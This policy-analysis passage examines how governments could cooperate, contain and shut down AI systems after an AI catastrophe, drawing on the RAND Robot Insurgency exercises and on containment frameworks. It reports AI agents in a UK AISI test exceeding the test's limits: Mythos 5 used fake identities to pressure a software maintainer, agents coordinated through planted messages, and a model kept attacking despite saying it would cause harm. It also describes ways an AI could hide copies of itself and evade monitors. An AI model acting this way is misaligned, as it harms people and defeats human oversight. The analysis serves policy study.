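Japan had no enemy to blame for the Fukushima nuclear disaster, and its government was close to the cause because the nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Officials also held back computer forecasts of where the radiation would drift, and some families fled into its path. TEPCO, the plant's operator, avoided the word "meltdown" for two months and apologised for this in 2016.

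People also judge what they can see of the response. After the 2017 Mexico City earthquake, general political trust fell by 11%, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *How Do Natural Disasters and the Efficacy of Disaster Relief Efforts Affect Political Trust* (2024). According to the same paper, trust can survive or even rise when help is fast and well organised. A long blackout is therefore especially dangerous for a government, because people notice every day that the power is still off.

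Fear seems to have two opposite effects on approval of leaders. Lehrer, in *Rallying around the leader in times of crises*, found in German pandemic data that people who felt threatened approved more of their leaders, while people who felt anxious approved less.

Trust may also depend on how severe the disaster is. *Women's Support Shaken*, a comparison across many countries, found that women had less political trust where natural disasters had affected a larger share of the population. If that holds for AI disasters, trust would be lowest after the ones most likely to reach the forcing threshold. Weak governments also seem to lose more trust, and for longer. Researchers writing in ThePrint found this pattern among people who had lived through epidemics.

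### A disaster the government had approved

Suppose investigators trace the hypothetical blackout to agents built on an American model that a federal agency had tested and several departments used. This case would be closer to Fukushima than to the September 11 attacks, because the government had endorsed the technology and government files would show what officials knew.

In the United States, critics would recall that in September 2026 President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). If the model that caused the catastrophe were Chinese, Beijing could find it even harder to avoid blame, because companies in China must register AI services with the state before offering them to the public.

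Most democratic governments would also have little public trust when the catastrophe began. The News Minute's *Trust in politics is in long-term decline around the world* describes 2025 research which found that citizens of democracies were gradually losing faith in their institutions. Across 33 countries in an OECD survey, 40% of people had fairly high trust in their national government and 43% had little or none. OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026) reports that 51% expected their government to be ready to protect lives in a large emergency, but only 42% expected it to regulate new technologies such as AI well.

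A leader could escape much of the blame by calling the blackout a foreign attack, and might gain public support if people believed it. The obvious suspect would be the other main AI power, whose agreement a joint body needs. This explanation would protect the government best at home, but it would also do the most damage to trust between governments. Leaders might sincerely believe it, since the early evidence would probably be ambiguous and they would have a strong incentive to read it as evidence of an attack.

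Leaders who admit failure can lose less public support than they fear. President Kennedy publicly accepted responsibility for the failed invasion of Cuba in April 1961, and his approval in Gallup's polls rose to 83%. But that failure happened abroad and had little effect on Americans' daily lives, whereas an AI catastrophe that cut off electricity for weeks would harm almost everyone.

### Experts who work for the companies

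Most people who could explain an AI system's actions work for the company that built it. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies and that the US government is "playing catch-up". It expects companies' voluntary sharing of information to prove insufficient as they come to have more to lose from openness. A catastrophe would give them much more to lose, and engineers who had willingly briefed officials might hire lawyers and stop talking.

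CNAS recommended making the government's AI testing centre, then called CAISI, its main source of technical expertise, and funding it properly. A year later the centre, renamed CAISSI, had a budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. ABC News reports that it had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, after one director lost the job within days and the next resigned within months.

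Two former officials said the White House had also asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics worry this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money. After a catastrophe the critics' worry would matter more, because Beijing would have little reason to believe a report that the White House might have edited.

If each expert cost $250,000 a year, $10 million would pay for 40 experts for one year and leave nothing for computing. The top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff.

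The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 shows how a government can depend on a company it no longer trusts. After BP's well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, the US government had no equipment of its own that could seal it, so BP's engineers did the work, which took 87 days. BP told Congress that about 5,000 barrels a day were leaking. Government scientists later put the rate above 50,000, and in 2012 BP pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress.

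The US government could use BP's experts and catch its false figures because it had scientists who could measure the oil leak themselves. An AI company that had lost its reputation could still be useful, provided someone outside it could check its work, but few people in government could do so at present.

If the catastrophe shut down the offices of the company that built the dangerous system, scattered its staff and destroyed its records, there might be nobody who knew exactly how the system was trained or what access it had. Engineers from rival companies understand similar systems and could help a great deal, but they would lack those details and might also want to see a competitor ruined. Foreign institutes and universities are more independent but usually know less about the newest models.

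Even an honest and undamaged company could probably not spare many of its best staff for treaty talks until the emergency was over.

### Agreeing on what happened

States need some agreement about what went wrong if they are to share control, and a government can prevent that agreement for years by hiding the evidence. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons plant, but some respected American scientists found the Soviet account plausible, and the argument lasted until President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. Both countries belonged to the treaty banning biological weapons throughout, but the treaty had no inspectors to settle the question.

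The evidence after an AI catastrophe would be easy to dispute. Computer logs are stored on machines that a company or a government controls, and anyone with enough access can alter the logs. Chinese investigators would have little reason to accept an American company's logs as proof, or the reverse. Players in a RAND crisis exercise had to ask who was responsible for an AI attack.

Forged messages would add to the confusion. In mid-2025 an impostor used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and contacted three foreign ministers. American officials said the attempts failed. A ministry that doubts such a message can normally call Washington to check, but after a disaster it might have no line it trusted. A government could also dismiss a real but unwelcome message as a forgery.

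The public would also struggle to tell real government messages from fake ones. When hackers put a fake video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender on a news site in March 2022, he quickly posted a denial, and few people seem to have believed the fake. To counter it, he needed a working network and viewers who were inclined to trust him.

Officials might also be unable to tell whether their own AI tools were reliable. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture who thinks staff cuts have made it unworkable to keep a person involved in what AI systems do. Outside checks are weak too. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) found that cloud companies pay the assessors who verify their security claims for the government. The small federal office responsible for the security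 of cloud services was an early target of cuts.

An AI tool's findings are less useful when officials doubt the tool. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an intruder is still in a ministry's network, and officials use an AI tool to search for one. If a sound tool that detects 90% of intruders and never raises a false alarm found nothing, the chance that an intruder remained would fall to 9%.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that any intruder has also corrupted the tool, so that it always reports a clean network. The same report then lowers the chance of an intruder only to 27%. If an intruder who corrupted one copy of the tool would have corrupted both, a second clean report from another copy lowers it only to 23%. A second clean report from a separately built tool, with its own 30% risk of being corrupted, would lower it to 12%. A government that buys all its AI from one company would not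 have that option.

### Turning to an international body

Some people might want an international body more after their national institutions fail. The Italian constitution of 1948 and the West German one of 1949 expressly allow the state to limit its sovereignty for international cooperation. Their drafters had seen their national institutions fail disastrously, and both countries then joined the European Coal and Steel Community. Similarly, voters who thought their government had let AI companies cause a blackout might welcome foreign inspectors in the data centres.

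Studies of COVID-19 give this idea limited support. In Italy, Colloca and colleagues found that trust in the European Union and the United Nations fell in the first months of the pandemic, while trust in national politicians rose. Trust in the two international bodies later returned to its old level, but trust in the politicians ended up lower than before. The international bodies therefore gained trust only relative to national politicians, and only after the early rise in trust in those politicians had ended.

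Australian Times describes an experiment with more than 2,000 people in each of four European countries. Those who had first been thinking about the pandemic expressed less trust in their politicians and in the EU. SciTechDaily reports a more encouraging result from a University of Cambridge study of 109 countries, which found that people became more willing to trust experts. That could help a technical body. But trust in governments rose as well, so government failure does not explain the increased trust in experts.

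Greece is a clearer counterexample, because Greeks lost faith in their own politicians without becoming keener on foreign control. The economy shrank by a quarter after 2008, and by 2012 only 7% of Greeks tended to trust their government, compared with an average of 44% before the crisis. The OECD notes that trust rose again in 2015 with a new government that promised to end austerity. International lenders had demanded that austerity, and 61% of voters rejected their terms in a referendum that July. Ntounias warns that disasters combined with low trust could also help anti-system parties into office, which would weaken the state further.

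Euro area governments pooled power over their largest banks when public trust was very low. In December 2012, their finance ministers agreed to put these banks under the direct supervision of the European Central Bank (ECB), which took over in November 2014. They could do this largely because the ECB already existed and most voters had no direct say. Low public trust may be less of an obstacle to steps officials can take by themselves than to steps that need a public vote.

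In the US Senate, a treaty almost always needs votes from both parties. Bell reports that 26% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats trusted the federal government in September 2025. China's leaders face no comparable vote, but they still pay attention to the public. In December 2022, they dropped most of their COVID-19 restrictions within weeks of street protests.

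## When the responsible AI systems are still running

Governments can recover from an AI catastrophe much more easily once the systems that caused it have stopped. If criminals used a company's AI model to write software that disabled hospitals in several countries, the company could close their accounts or withdraw the model within hours. Repairing the hospitals would still take weeks, but the repairs would probably last.

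In the invented blackout, the AI agents may still be active in the third week, undoing repairs and reading governments' messages.

Withdrawing a model only works if nobody else has a copy. If the developer has published the weights, or someone has stolen them, anyone with enough chips can keep running the model. Some damage also continues after the AI has stopped. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, imagines an agent that spreads malware through many previously unknown software flaws before its developers shut it down. The malware would remain, but without the agent it could not find new ways in once defenders had closed the old ones.

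### What counts as loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets two conditions for loss of control. At least one general-purpose AI system must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". A chatbot that ignores an instruction does not meet the second condition, because its developer can switch it off.

Other definitions of loss of control are looser. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a statement from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, includes any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. The stricter definition is more useful here because governments keep most of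 their capacity after an event that people can easily end.

Gruetzemacher bases a plan for such emergencies on whether regaining control of the AI system is "extremely costly" or "impossible". If it is extremely costly, governments need ways to contain the system, remove it and repair the damage. If it is impossible, no response will work, so only measures taken beforehand can help. For example, power stations could keep physical off switches that no software can override. Permanent loss of control would not always mean extinction, but people would have to live with the result indefinitely.

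A joint body could help if stopping the AI systems would be extremely damaging but still possible. If they could not be stopped, the body could do only what the systems allowed. Leaders in the middle of a crisis probably could not tell which situation they were in, and a system that could still be stopped when talks began might be impossible to stop by the time the talks ended.

Gruetzemacher also distinguishes accidents from adversarial AI systems. In an accident, many AI systems might react to each other faster than people can supervise them, as trading programs do in a market crash. Disconnecting the systems stops the process. An adversarial system resists attempts to stop it, so governments have to keep each restriction in place until they have checked that the system is gone.

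Confirming that no copies of an AI system remain could be very hard. An adversarial system might hide pieces of its weights on thousands of home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system once governments are less alert. It would need access to a huge number of devices, and the revived system would run slowly. But a government that could not rule this out would not know whether the catastrophe had ended.

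### How a continuing cause lowers capacity

While an attack continues, repairs may not last. Suppose a disaster leaves 40% of a government's services working, and each week engineers repair 30% of whatever is broken. If the AI agents responsible have stopped, more than 80% of services will be working within four weeks. If the agents are still running and disable 20% of working services each week, recovery will stall at 60%, where the new damage equals the repairs.

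In general, the working share settles at *b*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the share of working services lost each week and *b* is the share of broken ones repaired each week. If verifying an agreement requires 80% and the working share settles below that, the repair time (*R*) in the earlier inequality is infinite. No period of willingness (*W*) is then long enough unless engineers learn to block the attacks and reduce *a*, though the agents might be learning too.

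Governments would also have trouble trusting their communications. Technicians can clean a line once after an attack has ended, but an intruder that is still active could return the next day. Leaders could still agree to stop AI development by sending envoys or by using a link like the teleprinter hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Its encryption tapes travelled through their embassies, so someone tapping the cable could not read the messages. Verifying that everyone had stopped would be much harder, because chip registers, camera footage and power readings would have to pass through computers that the intruder might have reached.

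Treaty talks would be short of experts for as long as the attack lasted, because the people who understood the AI agents best would be busy fighting them.

An agreement would also have to work almost immediately. The November draft described earlier gives states 120 days to register their chips, which is quick for a treaty. If an escaped system began as one copy on 16 chips and doubled every week, then after 17 weeks, just before that deadline, it would occupy about 2.1 million chips, or roughly a tenth of the world's frontier AI chips.

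The doubling rate is invented, and a real system would have to break into or rent all those computers. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. The arithmetic still shows why the first days matter. Gruetzemacher describes a short window in which a capable system has escaped but still depends on computers that people can identify and switch off. If an agreement takes effect after that window, the system will already have spread much more widely.

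### The Robot Insurgency exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports how American officials and analysts handled a simulated crisis of this kind. The RAND team ran the exercise, called Robot Insurgency, four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation.

Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seven were current or former senior officials, 10 were other current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix ranged from a group made up entirely of officials to one with 11 analysts and one official. The current officials came from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies.

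The participants played members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security. A facilitator played the national security adviser. Apart from the crisis, the world was much like that of 2025.

In the first turn, a cyberattack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and the controls of water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States, and intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players must advise the president on how to respond and prevent another attack.

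In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

#### Choosing a response without knowing the culprit

The players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's role |
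|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| Uncontrolled AI agents | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Essential partner |

Smith and colleagues report that the players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it to cooperate closely against a rogue AI. The right response to one attacker could therefore be disastrous if another was responsible.

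Officials who could not wait for proof would have to weigh the harm from each possible mistake. For example, treating a Chinese attack as a rogue AI might do the United States 100 units of harm, while treating a rogue AI as a Chinese attack might do 300, because it would turn the most important partner into an enemy. Mobilising would then make sense only if officials thought the chance of Chinese responsibility was above 75% (300 divided by 400). If the two figures were reversed, the threshold would be 25%. Two sensible advisers could therefore see the same evidence and recommend opposite policies because they judged the harms differently.

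The players found some measures that would help regardless of who was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A government could start all of these before it knew the cause, though none would bring China closer to cooperating.

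#### Doubts about shutting systems down

In all four runs, the players doubted that the government could shut down vulnerable machines on a large scale. They did not know which machines were most at risk, or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. When they tried to decide which infrastructure to disconnect first, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

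Private companies own and operate most of these machines, and many come from abroad, so officials would need help from both those companies and foreign manufacturers. Some players thought off switches would have to be physical parts of the machines, because an intruder could disable a software switch. In the second turn, players wanted to attack the agents directly but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics and would themselves do great damage.

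Many players thought the agents might have spread too far by the second turn for any response to be effective. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telephone and internet equipment, so the government would need a separate, trusted way to communicate.

#### Talking to China

Every group wanted a back channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI, set up before any crisis. The two governments have since agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, which could serve this purpose if it survived the attack.

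The players' other requests offer less support for a joint body. Smith and colleagues list seven main capabilities and five plans that the players wanted, which don't include a halt to AI development or a shared institution to control it. In every run, at least some players wanted a plan to keep AI research going during the attack, because they expected to need AI to defend against AI. The players' task was to advise on an immediate American response, so they had little reason to design institutions. But their requests suggest that a government under attack by AI agents might want to develop its own AI faster.

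### What role-play can show

An exercise like this is useful for finding out what officials would want to know and which tools they would lack. All four groups, some including people who had held senior posts, had trouble with attribution and shutdown, so real officials probably would too.

The exercise cannot show how likely such an attack is, because its designers chose to include one. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the players' hopes of cooperation were not tested. The players also avoided the hardest part of attribution, because after a week they learned from the script who was responsible and could believe it. A real president might get a report that half the intelligence agencies disputed, and the Chinese government might reject it as a pretext.

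People also behave differently when a decision has consequences. The players had slept normally and knew they would go home after two hours. Two-thirds of them were analysts, and RAND had chosen many of the officials for their work on AI or interest in it, so the players may have accepted the idea of a rogue AI sooner than a typical cabinet would.

Four runs are also too few to show which policies work best, and the designers made small changes to the scenario between runs. Smith and colleagues intend to draw conclusions about policy only after many more runs. They suggest repeating the scenario with players who can trace the attack quickly, or with better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those runs with the originals would be a better test of whether attribution is the obstacle.

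### How close current systems are

In July 2026, some AI agents acted against real people during a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test that gave seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks. Staff had deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of 122 attempts and took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions affected nine out of 43 attempts.

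In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. One agent also left public messages for other agents attempting the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. AISI found no resulting harm.

By the standard of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this fell far short of loss of control. AISI owned the computers the agents ran on and stopped every attempt within an hour of its first security alert. None of the agents tried to break out of the secure environment that separated them from the institute's other systems. They stopped when someone switched them off, as in the example of the criminals' model.

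But the unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed. AISI also says that stopping the attempts sometimes depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

Finding out whether anything similar has happened elsewhere can take much longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which its models gained access to outside systems during tests. The company found three by searching about 141,000 records of model activity. It didn't find the fourth, from January, until August because the first search had left out some records. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Anthropic had the records, experts and working offices to do this. A government searching damaged networks for an agent that was trying to hide would find it much harder.

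Asking an AI system about its intentions may not help much either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the July attack in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the target was a real person outside the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm someone real, but it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause harm.

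The RAND players wanted to understand a rogue agent's motives and communicate with it. These results suggest that even if an agent answered, its promises would be poor evidence of what it would do next.

Expert bodies have been cautious about how strongly such incidents point to a real loss of control. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported early signs of the necessary abilities, but also that AI agents still failed too often on long tasks. The finding about long tasks dated quickly, since OpenAI's models had taken over AISI's hardest simulated network without human help by December. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still described the evidence as being about separate abilities, rather than as showing that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

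The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its statement in September, after AI agents being tested at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded that stopping those agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

### A common enemy

A continuing threat might make cooperation easier. The surges in public support described earlier faded within months, partly because the danger had passed or people had grown used to it. If AI agents were still cutting off electricity a year later, governments could not turn to other matters, and *W* might last as long as the attack did. Rival states would also share an enemy. In his speech at the UN Security Council, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called uncontrolled AI a threat that "none of its members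 would choose".

The Second World War supports this argument. Within two months of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States and Britain had set up the Combined Chiefs of Staff, which directed their joint strategy. They later put forces from both countries under single commanders. Few states have pooled so much power so quickly, and the two countries did it because the danger was still there.

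However, the United States and Britain already trusted each other. The Soviet Union was fighting the same enemy, but it never joined the Combined Chiefs and kept its forces under its own command. In this respect, the United States and China are more like the United States and the Soviet Union. The wartime alliance also broke down soon after the enemy's defeat, as the Baruch Plan came up for negotiation. Two rivals could unite to fight AI agents and still refuse to give up their own AI programmes afterwards.

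A capable AI adversary could also try to divide the governments opposing it. Suppose two countries can stop the agents only if both shut down their infected data centres. Each country loses *c* by shutting down, and stopping the agents is worth *B* to each. A government will shut down only if *qB* is greater than *c*, where *q* is the probability it assigns to the other doing the same. If *c* is 20 and *B* is 100, it must be more than 20% confident that its rival will shut down too. A worsening attack raises *B*, so less confidence is enough, which is why a common enemy can make rivals more likely to cooperate. But the agents could win by lowering *q*, for instance by forging orders that suggest the other country is keeping its data centres on.

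The AI systems could divide allied governments without lying. In April 1943, Germany announced that it had found the graves of thousands of Polish officers at Katyn, in Russia, and correctly accused the Soviet Union of killing them. The Polish government in exile asked the Red Cross to investigate, and Stalin broke off relations with it within two weeks. The larger alliance survived because Britain and the United States still needed the Soviet army. An AI system that had read two allied governments' files might find many such secrets. It could also leave one country's power on and cut off the other's, which might lead the second country to suspect that the first had made a deal.

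In the first turn of the RAND exercise, uncertainty alone led the players to consider preparing for conflict with China. They also worried that China or other states would take advantage of the crisis, and asked for ways to deter them. Once the players knew AI agents were responsible, they saw a need to cooperate with Beijing. This supports the common-enemy argument, but only for governments that can establish the cause and believe each other about it.

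The prospects for cooperation between Washington and Beijing depend on what kind of AI system is still running. Gruetzemacher describes a swarm of fairly simple agents that copy themselves across cloud services and home devices. They would be very hard to remove, so the pressure on governments to cooperate would last, but they might be incapable of planning a campaign to turn one government against the other. A more sophisticated system would give the two governments a stronger reason to cooperate but would also be much better at preventing them from doing so.

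## Damage done by shutting AI systems down

A government whose networks contain uncontrolled AI agents may have to switch those networks off, losing capacity to its own response as well as to the incident. For example, agents might knock out a quarter of a country's services. If the government then disconnects its cloud data centres and long-distance networks to stop them, and this takes down 40% of the services still working, 45% of the original services remain (0.75 × 0.6). The shutdown would account for 30 percentage points of the loss and the agents for 25.

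Shutting AI systems down could therefore push an incident past the disabling threshold, even if it had looked well short of it. The losses from a shutdown differ somewhat from those caused by the incident itself. A government can choose what to switch off, so it can spare hospitals and the hotline to its rival, and the equipment stays undamaged. Spain and Portugal had their undamaged grids running again within a day of a blackout. But it is hard to know when it is safe to switch everything back on.

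### Containing an AI system and removing it

Gruetzemacher divides the work after a loss of control into three stages. *Containment* means cutting the AI system off from the computers, networks and power it needs to act. *Neutralisation* means removing the contained system so that engineers can restore services safely. *Recovery* means repairing the damage, including any damage that containment caused.

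An AI system operating across the world would depend on data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Gruetzemacher lists them roughly in order of how much harm people would suffer from losing them, and sorts emergencies into three classes by how much of this infrastructure a government would have good reason to shut down:

| Class | What the response restricts | Measures against an accident | Measures against an adversarial system |
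|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One data centre at most | Automatic off switches, pauses until a person approves the next step | Closer monitoring, isolating particular machines, defensive AI |
| 1 | Cloud regions, networks, robots | Emergency orders from regulators, splitting up national networks | Cutting networks, denying the system compute, acting jointly with other states |
| 2 | Electricity and production over a wide area | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and factories despite catastrophic harm, to prevent something worse |

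Few emergencies are likely to fall between Class 0 and Class 1. An AI system that has escaped one data centre has probably spread to many, so Gruetzemacher doubts that closing just two or three would often be the right response. A government could go straight from a nearly harmless response to a very damaging one.

Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents, which act automatically and reset quickly. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut themselves down when a reading leaves the safe range. A breaker that fails should leave the system disconnected. A false alarm that closed one data centre for an hour would do little harm, but one that cut off a country's electricity could kill people, so software should not normally make Class 2 decisions.

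OpenAI built a similar system for its own agents after some of them broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and they must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

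A breaker triggered by a monitor won't trip if the monitor misses the problem. For a risk report on the older Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Half of the attacks were never detected, and only eight triggered an alert every time.

Gruetzemacher recommends that officials facing an adversarial system start with the narrowest measure and get approval from a higher level for each harsher one. This limits needless damage but also gives the system time to spread.

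Class 2 measures also require extremely high confidence that the threat is real, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone could reach it quickly.

### Why services cannot come straight back

Containment stops an AI system from acting but may leave it intact. If engineers reconnect the networks too early, the system can start again from roughly where it was, and the country will have suffered the damage of the shutdown without removing the threat. The system may also have learned how people respond.

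Neutralising AI systems after an accident could be quick. Engineers might only have to disable the feature that let AI programs trigger each other, then restart everything in a restricted "safe mode" while they check it. If a system were adversarial, the work might have no clear end, because nobody could easily prove that the last hidden copy was gone.

Governments could avoid the need for proof by never lifting the restrictions, or by replacing the computers and network equipment. Gruetzemacher thinks replacement would give almost complete confidence but considers it unlikely unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's existence. Governments could also restore electricity and leave the networks off. That would be hard on the economy, but governments could still negotiate fairly well, since envoys could travel and ministries would have light and heat. They could not monitor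 data centres remotely until the networks were restored.

The time neutralisation takes therefore counts towards the repair time (*R*) in the earlier inequality. If a state repairs all its equipment in two weeks but keeps its networks off for a year, its repair time is, for many purposes, a year.

### When a shutdown is worth its cost

Gruetzemacher proposes a proportionality rule: a government should use a containment measure only if it would prevent at least roughly as much harm as it causes. The framework applies this rule by setting a threshold for damage from the incident, about equal to the damage the measure would do. Damage already done is only a guide to the harm a shutdown could prevent, because a shutdown cannot undo it. An agent that has hurt nobody but is spreading fast could justify a harsher response than one that has wrecked a bank and stopped.

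Suppose AI agents have got into a country's cloud services. All the figures that follow are invented:

- The agents do $10 billion of harm a day, and slower methods would take 30 days to stop them, so the expected harm is $300 billion.
- Shutting down the cloud services would prevent 80% of this, or $240 billion.
- The shutdown costs $15 billion a day until engineers have neutralised the agents.

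If neutralisation takes 10 days, the shutdown costs $150 billion and leaves the country $90 billion better off overall. If it takes 30 days, the shutdown costs $450 billion and leaves the country $210 billion worse off. The country breaks even at 16 days.

In practice the cost would probably more than triple, because warehouses, fuel tanks and spare cash get people through the first few days and later days do more harm. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital systems for only days could cause severe shortages, because supply chains depend on them so heavily.

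The rule is also loose enough that it does not clearly forbid even the 30-day shutdown, since the $450 billion cost and the $240 billion benefit are of the same order of magnitude. Some looseness is sensible when every estimate is rough, but it makes the rule more useful for excluding wildly excessive measures than for settling close decisions.

Officials would also have to decide again as the shutdown dragged on, and they could make a reasonable decision each time and still regret having started. Suppose that on day 10 the engineers ask for another 15 days. Those days will cost $225 billion, while lifting the shutdown would let the agents resume and do the $240 billion of harm. Continuing is the better choice, but the whole shutdown will then have cost $375 billion to prevent $240 billion of harm.

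A dollar total of the damage from a shutdown leaves out the harm to negotiations between governments. If the shutdown cuts off the experts and communications they need to negotiate, governments may miss the period in which they are willing to build a joint body. The total also depends on whose losses a government counts. A government acting alone may give little weight to losses at hospitals abroad that use the same cloud services.

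### Three ways to act on the whole world

The most drastic measures would affect every country at once. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice: an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI tools that would attack the rogue system. Vermeer considered only an AI that is spreading across the world and is likely to bring imminent catastrophe, and found none of the three options reliable.

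#### An electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground sends out a pulse that induces a sudden voltage in wires and circuits. Near the pulse's peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a conductor one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, enough to destroy small components. A bomb has to explode less than 100 kilometres up to reach this strength on the ground, and each bomb would exceed three-quarters of the peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres.

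Vermeer uses that area to estimate how many weapons a global attack would take. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it means covering 15 million:

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations

The contiguous United States alone would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. They would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one, and nobody knows how much.

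Even 150 detonations might fail to disable many AI chips, their main target, while wrecking the grid that everyone relies on. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the field inside to about a tenth, and large data centres may be well shielded. Long power lines have no such protection and collect far more energy than short wires do. Losing the grid would hinder the AI too, but a data centre with generators could run for a while without grid power.

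For this reason, Vermeer requires the attack to harm the AI's ability to achieve its aims more than it harms people's efforts to survive. People would also still need to be able to respond to whatever the AI did next. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, the pulse would mainly disarm the AI's opponents.

For any shutdown, this condition is stricter than proportionality in one respect. A shutdown could prevent more deaths than it caused and still be a mistake if it destroyed half the AI's copies and left investigators with no working computers to find the rest.

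#### An internet shutdown

The internet has no central switch. Vermeer considers three ways of closing most of it:

- **Routing.** The biggest network companies constantly announce which addresses they can reach. If they all withdrew these announcements together, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. Washington would need control of nearly all of these companies, and most are probably based abroad.
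- **Domain names.** Computers look up the numerical address behind a name such as a company's website, and 12 organisations run the root servers at the top of this system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all the root servers stopped, most lookups would fail after about a day, once stored copies had expired.
- **Physical connections.** More than 1,000 exchanges join networks together, and there are over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and companies' private networks would still carry some.

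Vermeer thinks the domain-name system might be the easiest to shut down because of where its operators are. But shutting it down does poorly on the condition about relative harm. People need domain names because they cannot remember long numbers, whereas an AI system could store the numbers and keep using the internet. The AI might therefore lose very little, while banks, hospitals and negotiators would lose much of the internet.

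A successful shutdown would still only contain the system. People would then have to organise its removal across many countries without using the internet.

#### AI tools against AI

Vermeer describes two kinds of tool for use against a rogue AI system. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue system. "Hunter/killer" AI would search for copies of the rogue system and delete them. Both would have to be about as good at breaking into computers as the rogue system is.

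The hunter/killer tool also has to stay under human control, and the restrictions this requires might make it too weak to defeat the rogue system. Vermeer notes that its operators could make up for this by giving it whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to steal computing power wherever it could. Digital vermin could carry a built-in off switch, but the rogue system might find and use it.

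These tools would do much less harm to infrastructure than the other two options, and Vermeer thinks they are more likely to work, though nobody has built them. Gruetzemacher would use them mainly for neutralisation, because they cannot quickly cut a system off from its power and networks. They would also complicate a treaty to stop AI development, because a government relying on hunter/killer AI would want its biggest data centres running at full capacity, and a rival could not easily tell that work from the development the treaty banned.

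### How a lone shutdown would look from abroad

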